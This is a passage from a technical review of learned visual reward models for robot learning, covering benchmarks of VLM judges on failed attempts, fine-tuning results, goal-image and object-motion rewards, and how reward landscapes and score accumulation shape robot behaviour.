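A robot can also finish a task badly. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy used attempts from RoboArena to test whether reward models detect this. In each RoboArena trial, an evaluator writes an instruction, several unnamed policies attempt it from similar starting positions, and the evaluator scores every attempt from 0 to 100.

They compared three reward models. One was ReWiND, which they trained on Open X-Embodiment demonstrations and altered copies of them. It minimised

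Σ_t [ (r_t − t/T)² + (r̄_t)² ],

where r_t is the score for frame t of the original video and r̄_t the score for the same frame of the altered copy. The original gets its usual time labels and every frame of the copy gets zero. The other two were GVL, running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM tuned on automatically constructed progress labels.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy took pairs of attempts that the evaluator had scored differently and checked whether each model's total reward put them in the same order, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The orders matched for 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects. The match rate fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and was 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

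Some of this disagreement may come from adding up the scores. If each frame's score measures progress so far, a robot that gets most of the way quickly and then hovers can get a higher total than one that finishes late. But adding up the scores can't explain the errors in the frame-by-frame curves. In one attempt, a robot meant to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate spilled some outside it, and the GVL and ReWiND scores kept rising during the spill. In another, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards.

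In both accidents, the pouring motion continues and most of the task gets done, but something happens along the way that counts against the attempt. The successful recordings contain no such event, so shortening or reversing them does not produce this kind of failure.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy then added failures to GVL's prompt, which requires no training. They first tried written descriptions of common failures in each task, condensed from the evaluators' comments, but these hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures are easy to see, but was not enough for tool use.

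For the harder tasks, the prompt also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt. No person had written such scores, so GVL rated a pair of attempts ten times. The example used the worse attempt's ratings from a set that agreed with the evaluator about which attempt was better. Adding these scores raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one wiping attempt, only this version of the prompt made the score drop sharply when the robot let go of the wiper.

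The examples came from the same tasks as the attempts being tested. The result is encouraging for someone who knows how a robot tends to fail at a particular task, but it doesn't show that a few examples of failure prepare a model for unfamiliar kinds. It also suggests that a video of an accident is more useful when the moment of the accident is marked.

### Whether fine-tuning makes a better judge

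Lee et al. and Liang et al. both report that further training makes a VLM better at judging robots. RoboReward-8B ranked first of 22 models on its benchmark, with a mean absolute error of 0.665, against 0.892 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model it started from. On Robometer's real test, τ was 0.64 for Robometer and 0.50 for RoboReward-4B. Robometer still reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data.

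FailBench, from September 2026, points the other way. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, about three quarters of whose failures happened naturally, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They report balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised).

The best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The five models tuned to detect failures all scored below the general-purpose models, except the smallest. They also did no better than the models they started from.

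| Tuned model | After tuning | Before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian and FailSense each scored about the same on average as their starting models. Guardian improved substantially only on the two collections published by its own developers, where it scored 0.742 and 0.850, compared with 0.578 and 0.560 for its starting model. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.596, below its starting model's 0.639.

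RoboFAC-7B shows how a published score can mislead. In FailBench, it recognised all 30 failures in its builders' own collection but only 2 of the 30 successes, because it called almost everything a failure. The builders' own test set had 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same habits, the model would get

(960/1204) × 1 + (244/1204) × (2/30) ≈ 0.811

of those right, very close to the published accuracy of 0.806. Answering "failure" every time would give 0.797. Tuning had apparently changed the model's default answer more than its ability to judge a video. General models may lean the other way. When Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma 4, it often noticed a doubtful detail, such as a toy at the mouth of a drawer, and then declared success anyway.

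Part of the conflict with RoboReward comes from the use of different measures. Suppose four attempts have true grades of 5, 5, 3 and 2, and only a 5 counts as success. A model that grades them 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an MAE of 0.75, while one that grades them 4, 5, 3 and 2 has an MAE of 0.25. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75, because the first counts one of the two failures as a success and the second counts one of the two successes as a failure. Tuning can therefore lower a model's MAE without making it better at telling success from failure.

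That is roughly what happened on the kinds of data RoboReward uses. On FailBench's sample from RoboReward's benchmark, the tuned model and its starting model both scored 0.710. On the sample from RoboArena, the tuned model scored 0.690 and its starting model 0.680. Each sample has only 100 videos, so a modest gain could easily go undetected.

The test data explain more of the difference. RoboReward's benchmark contains new tasks, but they come from the same collections as its training data and have the same kinds of manufactured failures. FailBench changes the robot, the camera and the source of the failures at once. Nearly half of RoboReward's total loss on FailBench came from two collections, the real and simulated recordings that Liang and colleagues had published with Robometer. FailBench did not test Robometer, so it provides no evidence on whether a million varied recordings would have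 prevented the loss.

One experiment by Liang and colleagues even fits FailBench's result. They tuned a general model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on RoboFAC's roughly 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections. The tuned model's final rewards for successes and failures differed by an average of only 0.008. When they tuned Robometer on the same data, the gap was 0.302. A single collection of failures seems too narrow to turn a general model into a good reward model, but it can adapt a model that has already learned from many collections.

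*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards by using them to train policies on four simulated tasks. Policies trained with RoboReward-8B achieved no meaningful success, while those trained with plain yes-or-no answers from Qwen3-VL-8B solved some of the tasks some of the time. RoboReward was trained on data from real robots, so simulation was outside its training data. Its grading format may also have hurt the results. Gumbsch and colleagues rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1, so a failed attempt with a grade of 3 still earned half the reward.

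The newest results, from October 2026, are in *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), which tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on several kinds of label, including human judgements of each half-second of robot activity. On 40 held-out recordings of two-armed robots, the tuned model found 53.3% of the moments that people had marked as failures. None of the general models found more than 11.7%, and GPT-6 Astra found none. However, the tuned model also marked about 11% of normal moments as failures.

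On RoboReward's benchmark, the same model had a lower MAE than GPT-6 Astra (0.400 against 0.554). But Astra ranked attempts better on Robometer's real test, with a τ of 0.823 against 0.720. In RRM-Bench-1K, the tuned model, Flora-Rewarder, was among those that often indicated progress while the task was going backwards.

The results are compatible if tuning mostly helps with the kinds of failure and label in the training data and can weaken a model on others. A builder therefore has good reason to also test the untuned model on failures from the robot that will use the reward. General models are also improving quickly. On Robometer's real test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a τ of 0.642, well below Astra's.

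More failures won't help much if the camera hardly shows what went wrong. No model scored above 0.60 on FailBench's videos of precise assembly, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash find the region of the image that determined the outcome, then judge only that region. Its average over the collections rose from 0.773 to 0.797, but it still scored only 0.591 on assembly.

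### Changing the scene or the instruction

A few well-chosen failed attempts can sometimes replace a large collection. The most direct way to separate the hand's influence on the reward from the object's is to keep the hand's path the same and change where the object is.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) applies this idea to human corrections. Suppose a robot carries something over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The push also moves the arm away from a cup beside the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object the person cared about. The paper's method instead replays the same arm motion and lets the person move the laptop in virtual reality. Since only the laptop has moved, its position must be why the motion is now acceptable.

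Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup next to the laptop. None of their models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the object that mattered. When the laptop moved instead, a model that received each object's position relative to the gripper learned a cost function close to the true one. Two models that had to infer the relations themselves spread the cost over too wide an area. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, and the models received the objects' positions and types rather than images.

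The principle should carry over to a visual reward, although their experiment doesn't test that. An engineer could record a successful microwave opening, then replay the same arm motion with the microwave moved back a few centimetres so that the gripper closes on air. The two videos would show the same arm path but different outcomes. The microwave's new position could also become a cue, so the engineer would be wise to record successes there too. *CriticHack* used a related trick after training when it put the other drawers back without changing the arm.

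Gumbsch and colleagues leave the model alone and rewrite its instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts from 3 to 10 successful demonstrations. It cuts each one after every frame, which yields many short clips of unfinished work and some of finished work. A person has marked when each demonstration succeeds, so every clip has a correct yes-or-no answer. A second VLM looks at the mistakes that the reward model makes on these clips and proposes a better instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it raises

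(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted),

and repeats this 100 times. The small weight puts false positives first. In a task where a robot had to pick up a can and put it in a bin, the original instruction led the model to accept 26.1% of unfinished clips and all the finished ones. The new instruction led it to accept none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones.

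The score calculated with the formula rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model answer "no" every time would score 1.000, so the search can easily settle on a useless one. Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours, and all of them finish before the robot starts to practise.

The better instructions mostly describe how the scene looks once the task is done, such as a mug fully under the coffee machine. Some work even though they describe the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it as red.

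Policies trained with these instructions did better in simulation, by up to 40 percentage points on some tasks. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20 points higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success test. The real-arm result comes from one task and three training runs. A change of camera or lighting could also make a tuned instruction less reliable.

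Gumbsch and colleagues did not train their method on any failed attempts. Their negative examples are successful attempts cut short, so the arm and the object both stop early. Even with the new instruction, the model could in principle still accept an attempt in which the arm finishes its path without the object. An instruction that describes the object's final position makes this error less likely, and the robots' results suggest that such an instruction often works.

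The table matches common failures with the training examples most likely to cover them. Where no experiment tested a failure on its own, the match is inferred from what the example has in common with a successful attempt.

| Failure | Negative example that covers it | Cheaper example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before the task is done | Successful video cut short | None needed |
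| The robot carries the object back or closes the drawer again | Video played backwards | Video cut short, which contains no loss of progress |
| The robot does a different task | Successful video with an unrelated instruction | Video played backwards, which keeps the right instruction |
| The robot does the right action to the wrong object | Successful video with an instruction that names a similar object nearby, or a real wrong-object failure | Successful video with an unrelated instruction |
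| The gripper misses but the arm completes its path | Real or simulated miss in the same scene as the successes, or a replayed arm motion with the object moved | Video cut short, in which the arm stops too |
| The object falls while the arm carries on | Real or simulated drop, with the moment marked | Video played backwards, in which the arm retreats |
| The object ends up slightly out of place | Real near-miss with a human grade | Video cut short near the end, in which the arm's position can give the answer |
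| The robot spills, hits or damages something on the way | Real accident with a score for each moment | Written description of the accident |
| A part looks inserted but is not | Real failure filmed close enough to show the gap | Any failure filmed from too far away |

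## Choosing the goal, the inputs and the features

A reward can go wrong before anyone trains a model or collects a failed attempt, because the builder must first define the goal and choose the model's inputs. In the cloth-folding run where the robot skipped the grasp, the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners, so a robot could match part of the image exactly by moving its empty gripper there.

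### What a goal image specifies

A photograph of a finished task shows the object in its final place, but also the arm's pose, the lighting and anything else in view. A single distance over the whole image weights each of these by how much it changes the picture, which has little to do with how much it matters to the task.

A robot arm can contribute far more than a puck to the distance between two images, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the camera image has 200 × 200 = 40,000 pixels, of which the arm covers 4,000 and the puck covers 100. At the start, neither overlaps its position in the goal image. The arm then accounts for 8,000 differing pixels, half at its current position and half at its goal position, and the puck accounts for 200. If every differing pixel differs by 1, the distance between the images is the square root of the number of differing pixels.

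| Situation | Differing pixels | Distance to goal image |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,200 | 90.6 |
| Arm in its goal pose, puck not moved | 200 | 14.1 |
| Puck in place, arm back where it started | 8,000 | 89.4 |
| Both in place | 0 | 0 |

Moving the arm alone removes 84% of the distance, while pushing the puck into place and then withdrawing the arm removes about 1%. A lamp that shifts every pixel value by 0.1 adds 40,000 × 0.01 = 400 to the squared distance, twice as much as the puck contributes.

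A learned embedding weighs some pixels more than others, and a good one may give the puck far more influence than its share of the pixels. But training on elapsed time tends to favour the hand or arm, so the embedding may still give the puck too little influence.

In this example, photographing the goal with the arm out of the way replaces one fault with another. If the goal image shows the arm in its starting pose, the distance is 14.1 before the robot moves and rises to 90.6 when it reaches for the puck, so the reward discourages the reach. If the goal image contains no arm, the arm adds 4,000 differing pixels wherever it appears, and the robot can cut the distance from 64.8 to 14.1 by moving its arm out of the camera's view. To avoid both problems, the builder has to remove the arm from the current images as well as the goal image.

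A reward based on distance to the finished scene can also penalise a necessary detour. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues give the example of a robot that draws back to get a better grip. The robot is making progress, but the scene looks less like the goal, so the score may fall.

### Adding an intermediate goal

With HOLD, the time-remaining model, the robot got stuck on the drawer task because it matched the arm's final pose without pulling the drawer. Alakuijala and colleagues got past this by using two goal images, one for getting the gripper into the handle and another for the open drawer. The program switched to the second goal once the predicted distance to the first stayed below 1 for three steps in a row. The policy also received the current goal image as an input.

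With the extra image, HOLD's regression version did about as well on its own as the simulator's success signal. The contrastive version, combined with that signal, performed better after 150,000 steps than the signal alone did after 2.75 million.

This probably works because the arm's pose is a much better guide to each half of the task than to the whole. Getting the gripper into the handle depends mostly on the gripper's position. Once it is there, moving the arm to its final pose usually moves the drawer too.

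Someone has to choose and photograph the intermediate state for every task, and a fixed picture works only if the objects always start in the same place. Alakuijala and colleagues suggest that when object positions vary, HOLD may work better as a guide to exploration alongside a success signal than as the only reward. The switch between goals also depends on the learned distance, so it could happen too early if the gripper only looks as if it is in the handle.

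Dividing a task into stages can help even when the reward is free of visual errors. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) tested hand-designed rewards, calculated from the simulator's true state, on four long tasks such as opening a box and putting two shoes in it. A single reward for the whole task never led to a complete success. Giving each stage its own reward and its own policy raised average success to 49%. Some of this improvement may have come from the separate policies and from a planner that repositioned the arm between stages.

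### Taking the hand out of the picture

*Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (Chang, Prakash and Gupta, 2023) erases the hand or gripper from every image and fills the gap with a generative model. The model also receives three earlier frames, about 0.75 seconds apart, because they may show what the hand now covers.

To see whether this improves a reward, they trained networks to predict progress from a single image, using EPIC-Kitchens clips of people opening drawers (348 clips), cupboards (419) and fridges (261). One network was trained on the original images, a second on the images with the hand removed, and a third on the images with the hand removed and a green dot added at the highest point it had occupied. They tested all three on 25 recordings of a hand-held grabber tool, which looks more like a robot's gripper than a person's hand.

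They compared each frame's place in the recording with its place when sorted by predicted progress. With d_i as the difference between those two places and n as the number of frames, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 when the two orders agree and about 0 when the predictions are random.

| Input to the reward model | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
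| Original image | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Hand removed | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Hand replaced by a dot | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

Most of the improvement came from removing the hand. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the hand looking different from a gripper, which misleads a model trained on the original images. They added the dot because the hand's position relative to the drawer is useful.

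Like VOC, these correlations favour any score that rises with time, so they are weak evidence of how the model scores near-misses. The dot even restores the cue that can make a missed pull look successful to the model.

Their test on a real robot is more relevant. The robot had to learn how far to extend its arm towards a drawer before closing its gripper and pulling back. If it chose the wrong distance, it still made the pulling motion, but the drawer stayed shut. The reward was the predicted progress at the attempted grasp plus the predicted progress after the pull. After every 20 trials, the program kept the seven with the highest rewards and chose new distances close to theirs. The robot learned to open the drawer more reliably with the dot version than with either of the others. This is encouraging, but the robot only had to learn one number.

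Filling in one image took 13.6 seconds, so scoring every frame of a 150-frame attempt would take 34 minutes. Chang and colleagues also had to label 100 images by hand so that a network could find this robot's gripper. The filled-in region is partly a guess, so if an object moves while the hand covers it, the model could paint it back where it last appeared.

Sometimes the gripper is part of the task state. The robot that held the toy monkey just above the towel had failed because it had not let go. Removing the gripper from the image would make that failure harder to recognise.

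### Hiding the frame number

A video model can still use time as a cue after the hand is removed. Many of these models are transformers, which need a position code added to each frame to mark its place in the sequence. A model trained on elapsed time can read progress almost directly from these codes.

ReWiND, the reward model from Zhang and colleagues, takes 16 frames and adds a position code only to the first. The model can therefore compare later frames with the initial scene without receiving their positions in the sequence.

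ReWiND's rewound training videos also weaken the link between time and progress. Each video has an 80% chance of being rewound. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames run backward, so that the model learns to score attempts that nearly succeeded.

RynnValue, which estimates the seconds to completion, takes more precautions. According to Liang and colleagues, its builders sample frames at random intervals, shuffle their order and restrict which parts of the input can influence one another. On the robot videos in RRM-Bench-1K, the 4-billion-parameter version detected 51% of the steps in which the task went backward, compared with 26% for Robometer. But only 15% of the steps it labeled backward were actually backward, compared with 18% for Robometer. The models differ in many ways besides how they handle time, so this is weak evidence for any one precaution. The hand's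 position also remains visible in every frame when the frame number is hidden.

### Rewarding the motion of the object

Verghese and Atkeson, at Carnegie Mellon University, use videos of people doing one task instead of goal images. They train a network on these videos to predict how points in the scene will move by the next frame. When the robot attempts the task, their program finds the relevant object, tracks points on it and rewards the robot if those points move in the predicted direction.

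Let a_i be the predicted movement of point i on the object and b_i its observed movement. The reward for one step is

r_t = Σ_i max( a_i · b_i / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_i‖), 0 ).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. If the network predicts that a point will move 6 pixels right and it actually moves 3 right and 3 up, the point contributes 0.71. If the point moves left instead, it contributes 0, because the formula discards negative values. In practice the total lies between 0 and 1, which implies the program averages over the points.

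This reward was zero for the attempt in which the robot missed the microwave handle, because the door did not move. The robot's estimate of future reward dropped when it missed.

Verghese and Atkeson subtract background motion from the human videos, but not when they score the robot, whose camera is fixed. A robot with a moving camera would need this step too.

The real-arm experiment in which practice with VIP lowered success also tested this reward, with practice starting from the same policies. The table gives the average success after practice over three runs and the standard deviation between runs. The final policy from each run was tested 20 times.

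| Task | Starting policy | Trained with VIP | Trained with object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 45% | 23.3% ± 32.1 | 76.7% ± 20.8 |
| Fold the cloth | 45% | 8.3% ± 14.4 | 73.3% ± 7.6 |
| Wipe the counter | 40% | 21.7% ± 10.4 | 56.7% ± 12.6 |

Three runs is a small sample, and the microwave results vary widely. The cloth result is the most convincing because its gap of 65 percentage points is large compared with the spread.

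The advantage was less consistent in simulation, where the robot practised for 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000. Over eight runs per reward, the object-motion reward did better than VIP at opening a microwave, but the two did equally well at opening a cabinet, where a hand-designed reward based on the simulator's true state did no better. Verghese and Atkeson think more practice helps a robot overcome VIP's false positives.

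VIP's problem is also harder, because one model covers many tasks and uses only a goal image for a new one. Verghese and Atkeson train a separate motion model for each task, which takes 12 to 48 hours on two graphics cards and requires human videos of the task. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of tracking the object from the benefit of training for a single task.

In a test without object masks, the outlines that show which pixels belong to the object, the network had to predict the motion of every point in the scene. The reward became noisier, and the robot learned the simulated microwave task more slowly. Removing the masks also made the background correction impossible, so camera motion may have caused some of the harm.

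The formula also has gaps. A cosine measures direction but not distance, so the robot gets the same reward for moving the door one pixel as for moving it six. This helps a slow robot, but a jittery tracker could produce reward for an object at rest unless the program discards tiny movements. Because the formula ignores backward movement, the robot gets the same reward for pushing the door shut as for leaving it still.

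During testing, the robot exploited the reward by delaying completion. It received a reward whenever it moved the object the right way, and finishing the task ended the attempt, so it kept handling the object instead. Suppose it can finish in 30 steps at 0.8 per step, for a total of 24, or keep handling the object for 100 steps at 0.5, for a total of 50. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from the reward at every step, which changes these totals to −6 and −50. That solved the problem, but it relies on the attempt ending when the task is done, so something other than the motion reward has to detect completion.

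### Masks and graphs

A mask can also replace the goal image. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, gave a policy the camera image and a mask marking the object to reach. An object detector can generate a new mask at each step, so nobody has to photograph the finished task. These policies reached both familiar and new objects 99% of the time.

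They also made a reward from the mask. If the object fills a fraction f of the image, the robot receives

R = 2 / (1 + e^{−10f}) − 1.

An object that fills 2% of the image gives a reward of 0.10, and one that fills 20% gives 0.76. The camera sits on the robot, so the object looks bigger as the robot approaches. This reward is sensible for reaching an object, because the task is to get close. If the task were to open a microwave, a gripper hovering in front of the closed door would also score well. A mask restricts the reward to the right object, but the builder still has to choose a measurement that tracks progress on the task.

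GORDON measures how objects are arranged. It turns each frame into a graph with a node for each object, which records the object's type, position and size, and links that record the distances between objects. A network turns the graph into an embedding, and the reward is the negative distance to the average embedding of the final frames of successful demonstrations. When it combines the nodes, it gives each one the weight

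w = (1 + (α − 1) × active) × (1 − robot),

where "active" is 1 if the object has moved during the attempt and "robot" is 1 if the node belongs to the robot. With α = 2, as in the experiments, an object that has moved counts twice as much as one that has not, and the robot counts for nothing.

To see whether this helps, Protopapa and colleagues compared GORDON on the shoe task with XIRL, which embeds the whole image, and GraphIRL, which uses a simpler description of the objects. For each method, they divided the average total reward for successful attempts by the average for failed ones. All the rewards are negative, so a lower ratio means clearer separation, and a ratio above 1 means failures scored better. They repeated the test after changing the colours of the scene, and again after adding random errors to the objects' positions (about 1 cm) and sizes (about 5%).

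| Reward | Original scene | Colours changed | Position and size errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 0.898 | 1.759 | not tested |
| GraphIRL, with the robot | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.785 |
| GraphIRL, without the robot | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| GORDON, with the robot | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| GORDON, without the robot | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.583 |

After the colour change, XIRL gave failures better scores than successes. The other models take no colour input, so their results stayed the same. Leaving out the robot helped GORDON but made GraphIRL worse, perhaps because GraphIRL's simpler description had relied on the robot for information about the objects. Leaving out the robot is therefore worth testing in each system. These results come from a single task, and the errors even improved GORDON's ratio slightly, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

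GORDON's distance leaves out the robot but was still too imprecise near the goal. With the distance alone as the reward, policies opened the box 86.4% of the time but put the first shoe in only 2.5% of the time and never put in the second. Protopapa and colleagues then added a classifier that judged whether the objects were in a finished arrangement, and gave the robot a bonus when the classifier was confident that they were. Success on the three stages rose to between 95% and 98.8%.

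The classifier learned only from successful demonstrations, with the last 3% of each as positive examples and everything earlier as negative ones. Its input excludes the arm, so an arm that finishes its path without the shoe should not produce a false positive, but a shoe that lands slightly outside the box still might.

GORDON also finds intermediate goals automatically. Its reward tends to jump when a stage ends, so GORDON cuts the demonstrations at those jumps and trains a reward and a policy for each piece. Average success on the four long tasks was 74.4%, compared with 49% for hand-designed stages.

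All of these experiments used object types and positions directly from the simulator. A real robot would need a detector, which can lose an object or confuse it with another. The small random errors in the test do not represent such mistakes.

### What object-based rewards miss

Detection and tracking are the weak points on a real robot. A gripper often covers the object as it takes hold. When more than 30% of the tracked points on an object disappear, Verghese and Atkeson's program picks new ones using the object's mask. If the mask has slipped onto the gripper by then, the reward will follow the arm again.

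The program also has to find the right object. It searches five frames of the video for the named object and keeps the highest-scoring detection. If it mistakes the top drawer for the middle one, the robot gets full reward for opening the wrong drawer. Correct identification would prevent this, so there would be no need to re-render the other drawers in their starting positions as *CriticHack* did. But it requires a detector that can pick out the middle drawer, and learned rewards already did poorly with similar drawers.

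In some tasks, the object that matters barely moves. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot sweeps a rag across a table and stops while the stain is still there. A reward for moving the rag could be high throughout. Verghese and Atkeson's reward helped least on a wiping task, which involved sweeping coffee grounds into a bin with a folded towel. They attribute this to an inconsistent starting policy, so it isn't clear whether the reward was at fault.

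SPARTA, a method in the survey, is better suited to such tasks. It tracks the object's mask and has a VLM label regions within it, so the score can reflect changes in the object's condition. For the stain, a builder could similarly measure how much of the dirty area remains.

The right object can also end up in the wrong place. A robot that carries a cup to the wrong shelf may move it in roughly the right direction for most of the way. A program can catch this by checking a stated condition, such as "the cup is on the top shelf and the gripper is open", before it gives any reward for completion. Thea, another system in the survey, compares an image with a written condition and reports whether the step is in progress, has succeeded or has failed, along with its evidence.

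The check can fail if the condition is wrong or the model misreads the image. Some reward models write their own list of remaining steps before they score an attempt, and Liang and colleagues warn that a wrong list can produce a smooth score for the wrong procedure. In their benchmark, models that named the current stage first still reported a backward step about a third of the time when the task was moving forward. A condition check also gives the robot no guidance before it reaches the goal, so it works best as a bonus added to a reward that provides that guidance.

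## Reading the reward landscape

A robot in training responds only to the scores its reward model assigns to the situations the robot can reach, however that model was built. Together these scores form the reward landscape. An engineer can plot part of it before training starts, and the plot often shows where the robot is likely to get stuck.

### Two ways to plot it

The easier plot shows the score against time for a few recorded attempts. These should include a clean success, a near-miss, a stall, and a slip followed by a recovery, because a score that merely rises over time would look ideal if the plot showed only clean successes.

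It helps to draw a second line by hand showing how the task actually went. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for a real robot's attempt at a difficult insertion. Their model's score fell sharply at wrong insertions and misalignments and became high only near the end, much like the hand-drawn line. An older model followed that line less closely. The researchers chose this attempt to show their own model's strengths, but the plot is worth copying.

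The hand-drawn line needs rules, such as those Nie and colleagues wrote for their annotators. A failed grasp counts as lost progress only if the robot was already holding the object. New movement counts as a recovery only once the object is back in the state it had reached before the setback. A failed attempt may still end with some progress. Under these rules, the line stays level when the robot misses the microwave handle and its arm pulls back.

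The other plot maps the score over two quantities that the engineer controls, the position of the gripper and the state of the object. In a simulator, a program can place the gripper at 11 points along its path and the door at 11 angles, then render and score all 121 combinations. On a real robot, someone can set the door by hand and replay the arm's poses. A model that scores video needs a short clip for each combination, which takes longer.

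The choice of axes affects what a reward plot shows. *SLOPE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from rare rewards, plots reward over the two directions in which the robot's recorded states vary most. This plot can reveal a nearly flat reward, as it did for one of the methods tested. But each of these directions can mix information about the hand and the object. The plot also leaves out successful states because their high rewards would distort the picture, and an engineer looking for false peaks needs to see those states.

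### A peak, a valley, a plateau and a steady climb

The toy reward trained on successes alone, 0.05 + 0.81h + 0.09o, is simple enough to map by hand. Here h is the hand's progress along its path and o is the object's progress. The last column uses 0.01 + 0.23h + 0.49o, the reward fitted after adding failures to the training data.

| Situation | h | o | Trained on successes | Trained with failures |
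|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Hand backed off to regrasp | 0.7 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Near-miss | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Task finished | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Task finished, hand withdrawn | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

For a robot following the first reward, the near-miss is a local peak, even though the finished task scores higher in the table. A gripper that has closed on air has to go back to the handle before it can move the object, and every step back lowers the score. It is therefore worth marking on the map which moves are physically possible. The robot that carried its empty gripper to the far corner of the cloth and stopped there had probably reached such a peak.

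To retry, the robot must first accept a lower score. Backing off to h = 0.7 lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.62, and finishing the task then raises it only to 0.95, so the robot gives up 0.24 for the chance to gain 0.09. If a failed retry leaves the hand at 0.7, retrying raises the expected final score only when it works more than 73% of the time, because 0.24/(0.24 + 0.09) ≈ 0.73. With failures in the training data, the same retreat lowers the score by 0.07 and a successful retry ends 0.49 above where it started, so a retry is worthwhile if it works more than about 12% of the time.

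Even the second reward falls as the gripper returns to the handle after a missed pull. It should rise, because a robot with its gripper at the handle is closer to finishing than one that has just pulled without holding it. Alakuijala and colleagues argue that a learned distance leads to the right policy, but they assume this distance ranks all situations by the true time remaining. Both toy rewards violate that assumption at the near-miss.

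Some dips in the reward curve are correct. After a robot drops a cup, for example, the score should fall and stay low until the robot has the cup again. A dip is therefore hard to interpret without checking what happened to the object.

Once the hand has arrived, the first toy reward is nearly flat. Moving the object all the way adds 0.09, a ninth of what the hand's movement added. Noise in the hand cue alone shifts the score by about 0.08 from frame to frame, so the robot would struggle to detect any progress with the object. A flat score is a fault when the object is moving, though it is correct during a stall.

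When a reward model grades an attempt only once, at the end, the reward landscape is flat until then. When Verghese and Atkeson used RoboReward-8B's grade to train a robot on the simulated microwave task, the robot learned better than with the simulator's bare success signal but worse than with any of the rewards that scored every step.

The reward can rise steadily even while the robot stalls, drops the object or misses it. This rise is visible only in the plot of reward against time, because the reward map doesn't show time. In that plot, the slope hardly changes when the object stops moving.

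Tan and colleagues offer an optional check that can flatten a suspicious peak into a plateau. Their model estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current images with the start and once with the goal. The more the estimates disagree, the less the model changes its previous score. The researchers expect the estimates to diverge in unfamiliar situations, so the check should help there. But both estimates could be equally wrong about a near-miss that looks like a success.

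### How the rewards add up

Robots can behave differently on the same landscape because builders turn scores into rewards in different ways. Let S_t be the score at step t. If the reward at each step is the change in score, as in VIP, the intermediate scores cancel and an attempt of T steps receives a total reward of S_T − S_0. With the first toy reward, a success receives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and an attempt that stops at the near-miss receives 0.81, or 90% as much. With the second, a success receives 0.72 and the near-miss receives 0.23, or 32% as much.

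The valley cancels out of this total, but it can still trap a method that plans only a short way ahead. Ma and colleagues used VIP in a search that planned 12 steps at a time and judged each plan by its final distance to the goal image. If a regrasp takes 20 steps, any 12-step plan that begins one ends in the valley, so the search is likely to stay at the near-miss.

Discounting makes time in the valley costly even for a method that considers the whole attempt. Tan and colleagues show that, over a long attempt,

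Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (S_{t+1} − S_t) = −S_0 + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1} S_t.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^{t−1} add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of all later scores, with earlier ones counting more. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a retry is certain to work, but the score stays at the valley's level until it does. The robot then gains by retrying only if it can finish within 31 steps under the first toy reward, or within 208 under the second.

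Tan and colleagues conclude that rewarding changes in score encourages a robot to settle in a high-scoring state instead of risking the last part of the task. That is true when the last part adds little to the score or often fails. If the finished scene scores much higher and the robot can reach it quickly, the robot still gets more reward by finishing.

Other rewards equal the score at every step, or the score minus 1. Suppose the robot is at the near-miss with 80 steps left. It can wait there, or spend 10 steps at a score of 0.62 and then finish, which ends the attempt. Without discounting, the remaining rewards are as follows.

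| What each step pays | Wait | Retry and finish |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 0 | 0.09 |
| Score | 68.8 | 7.15 |
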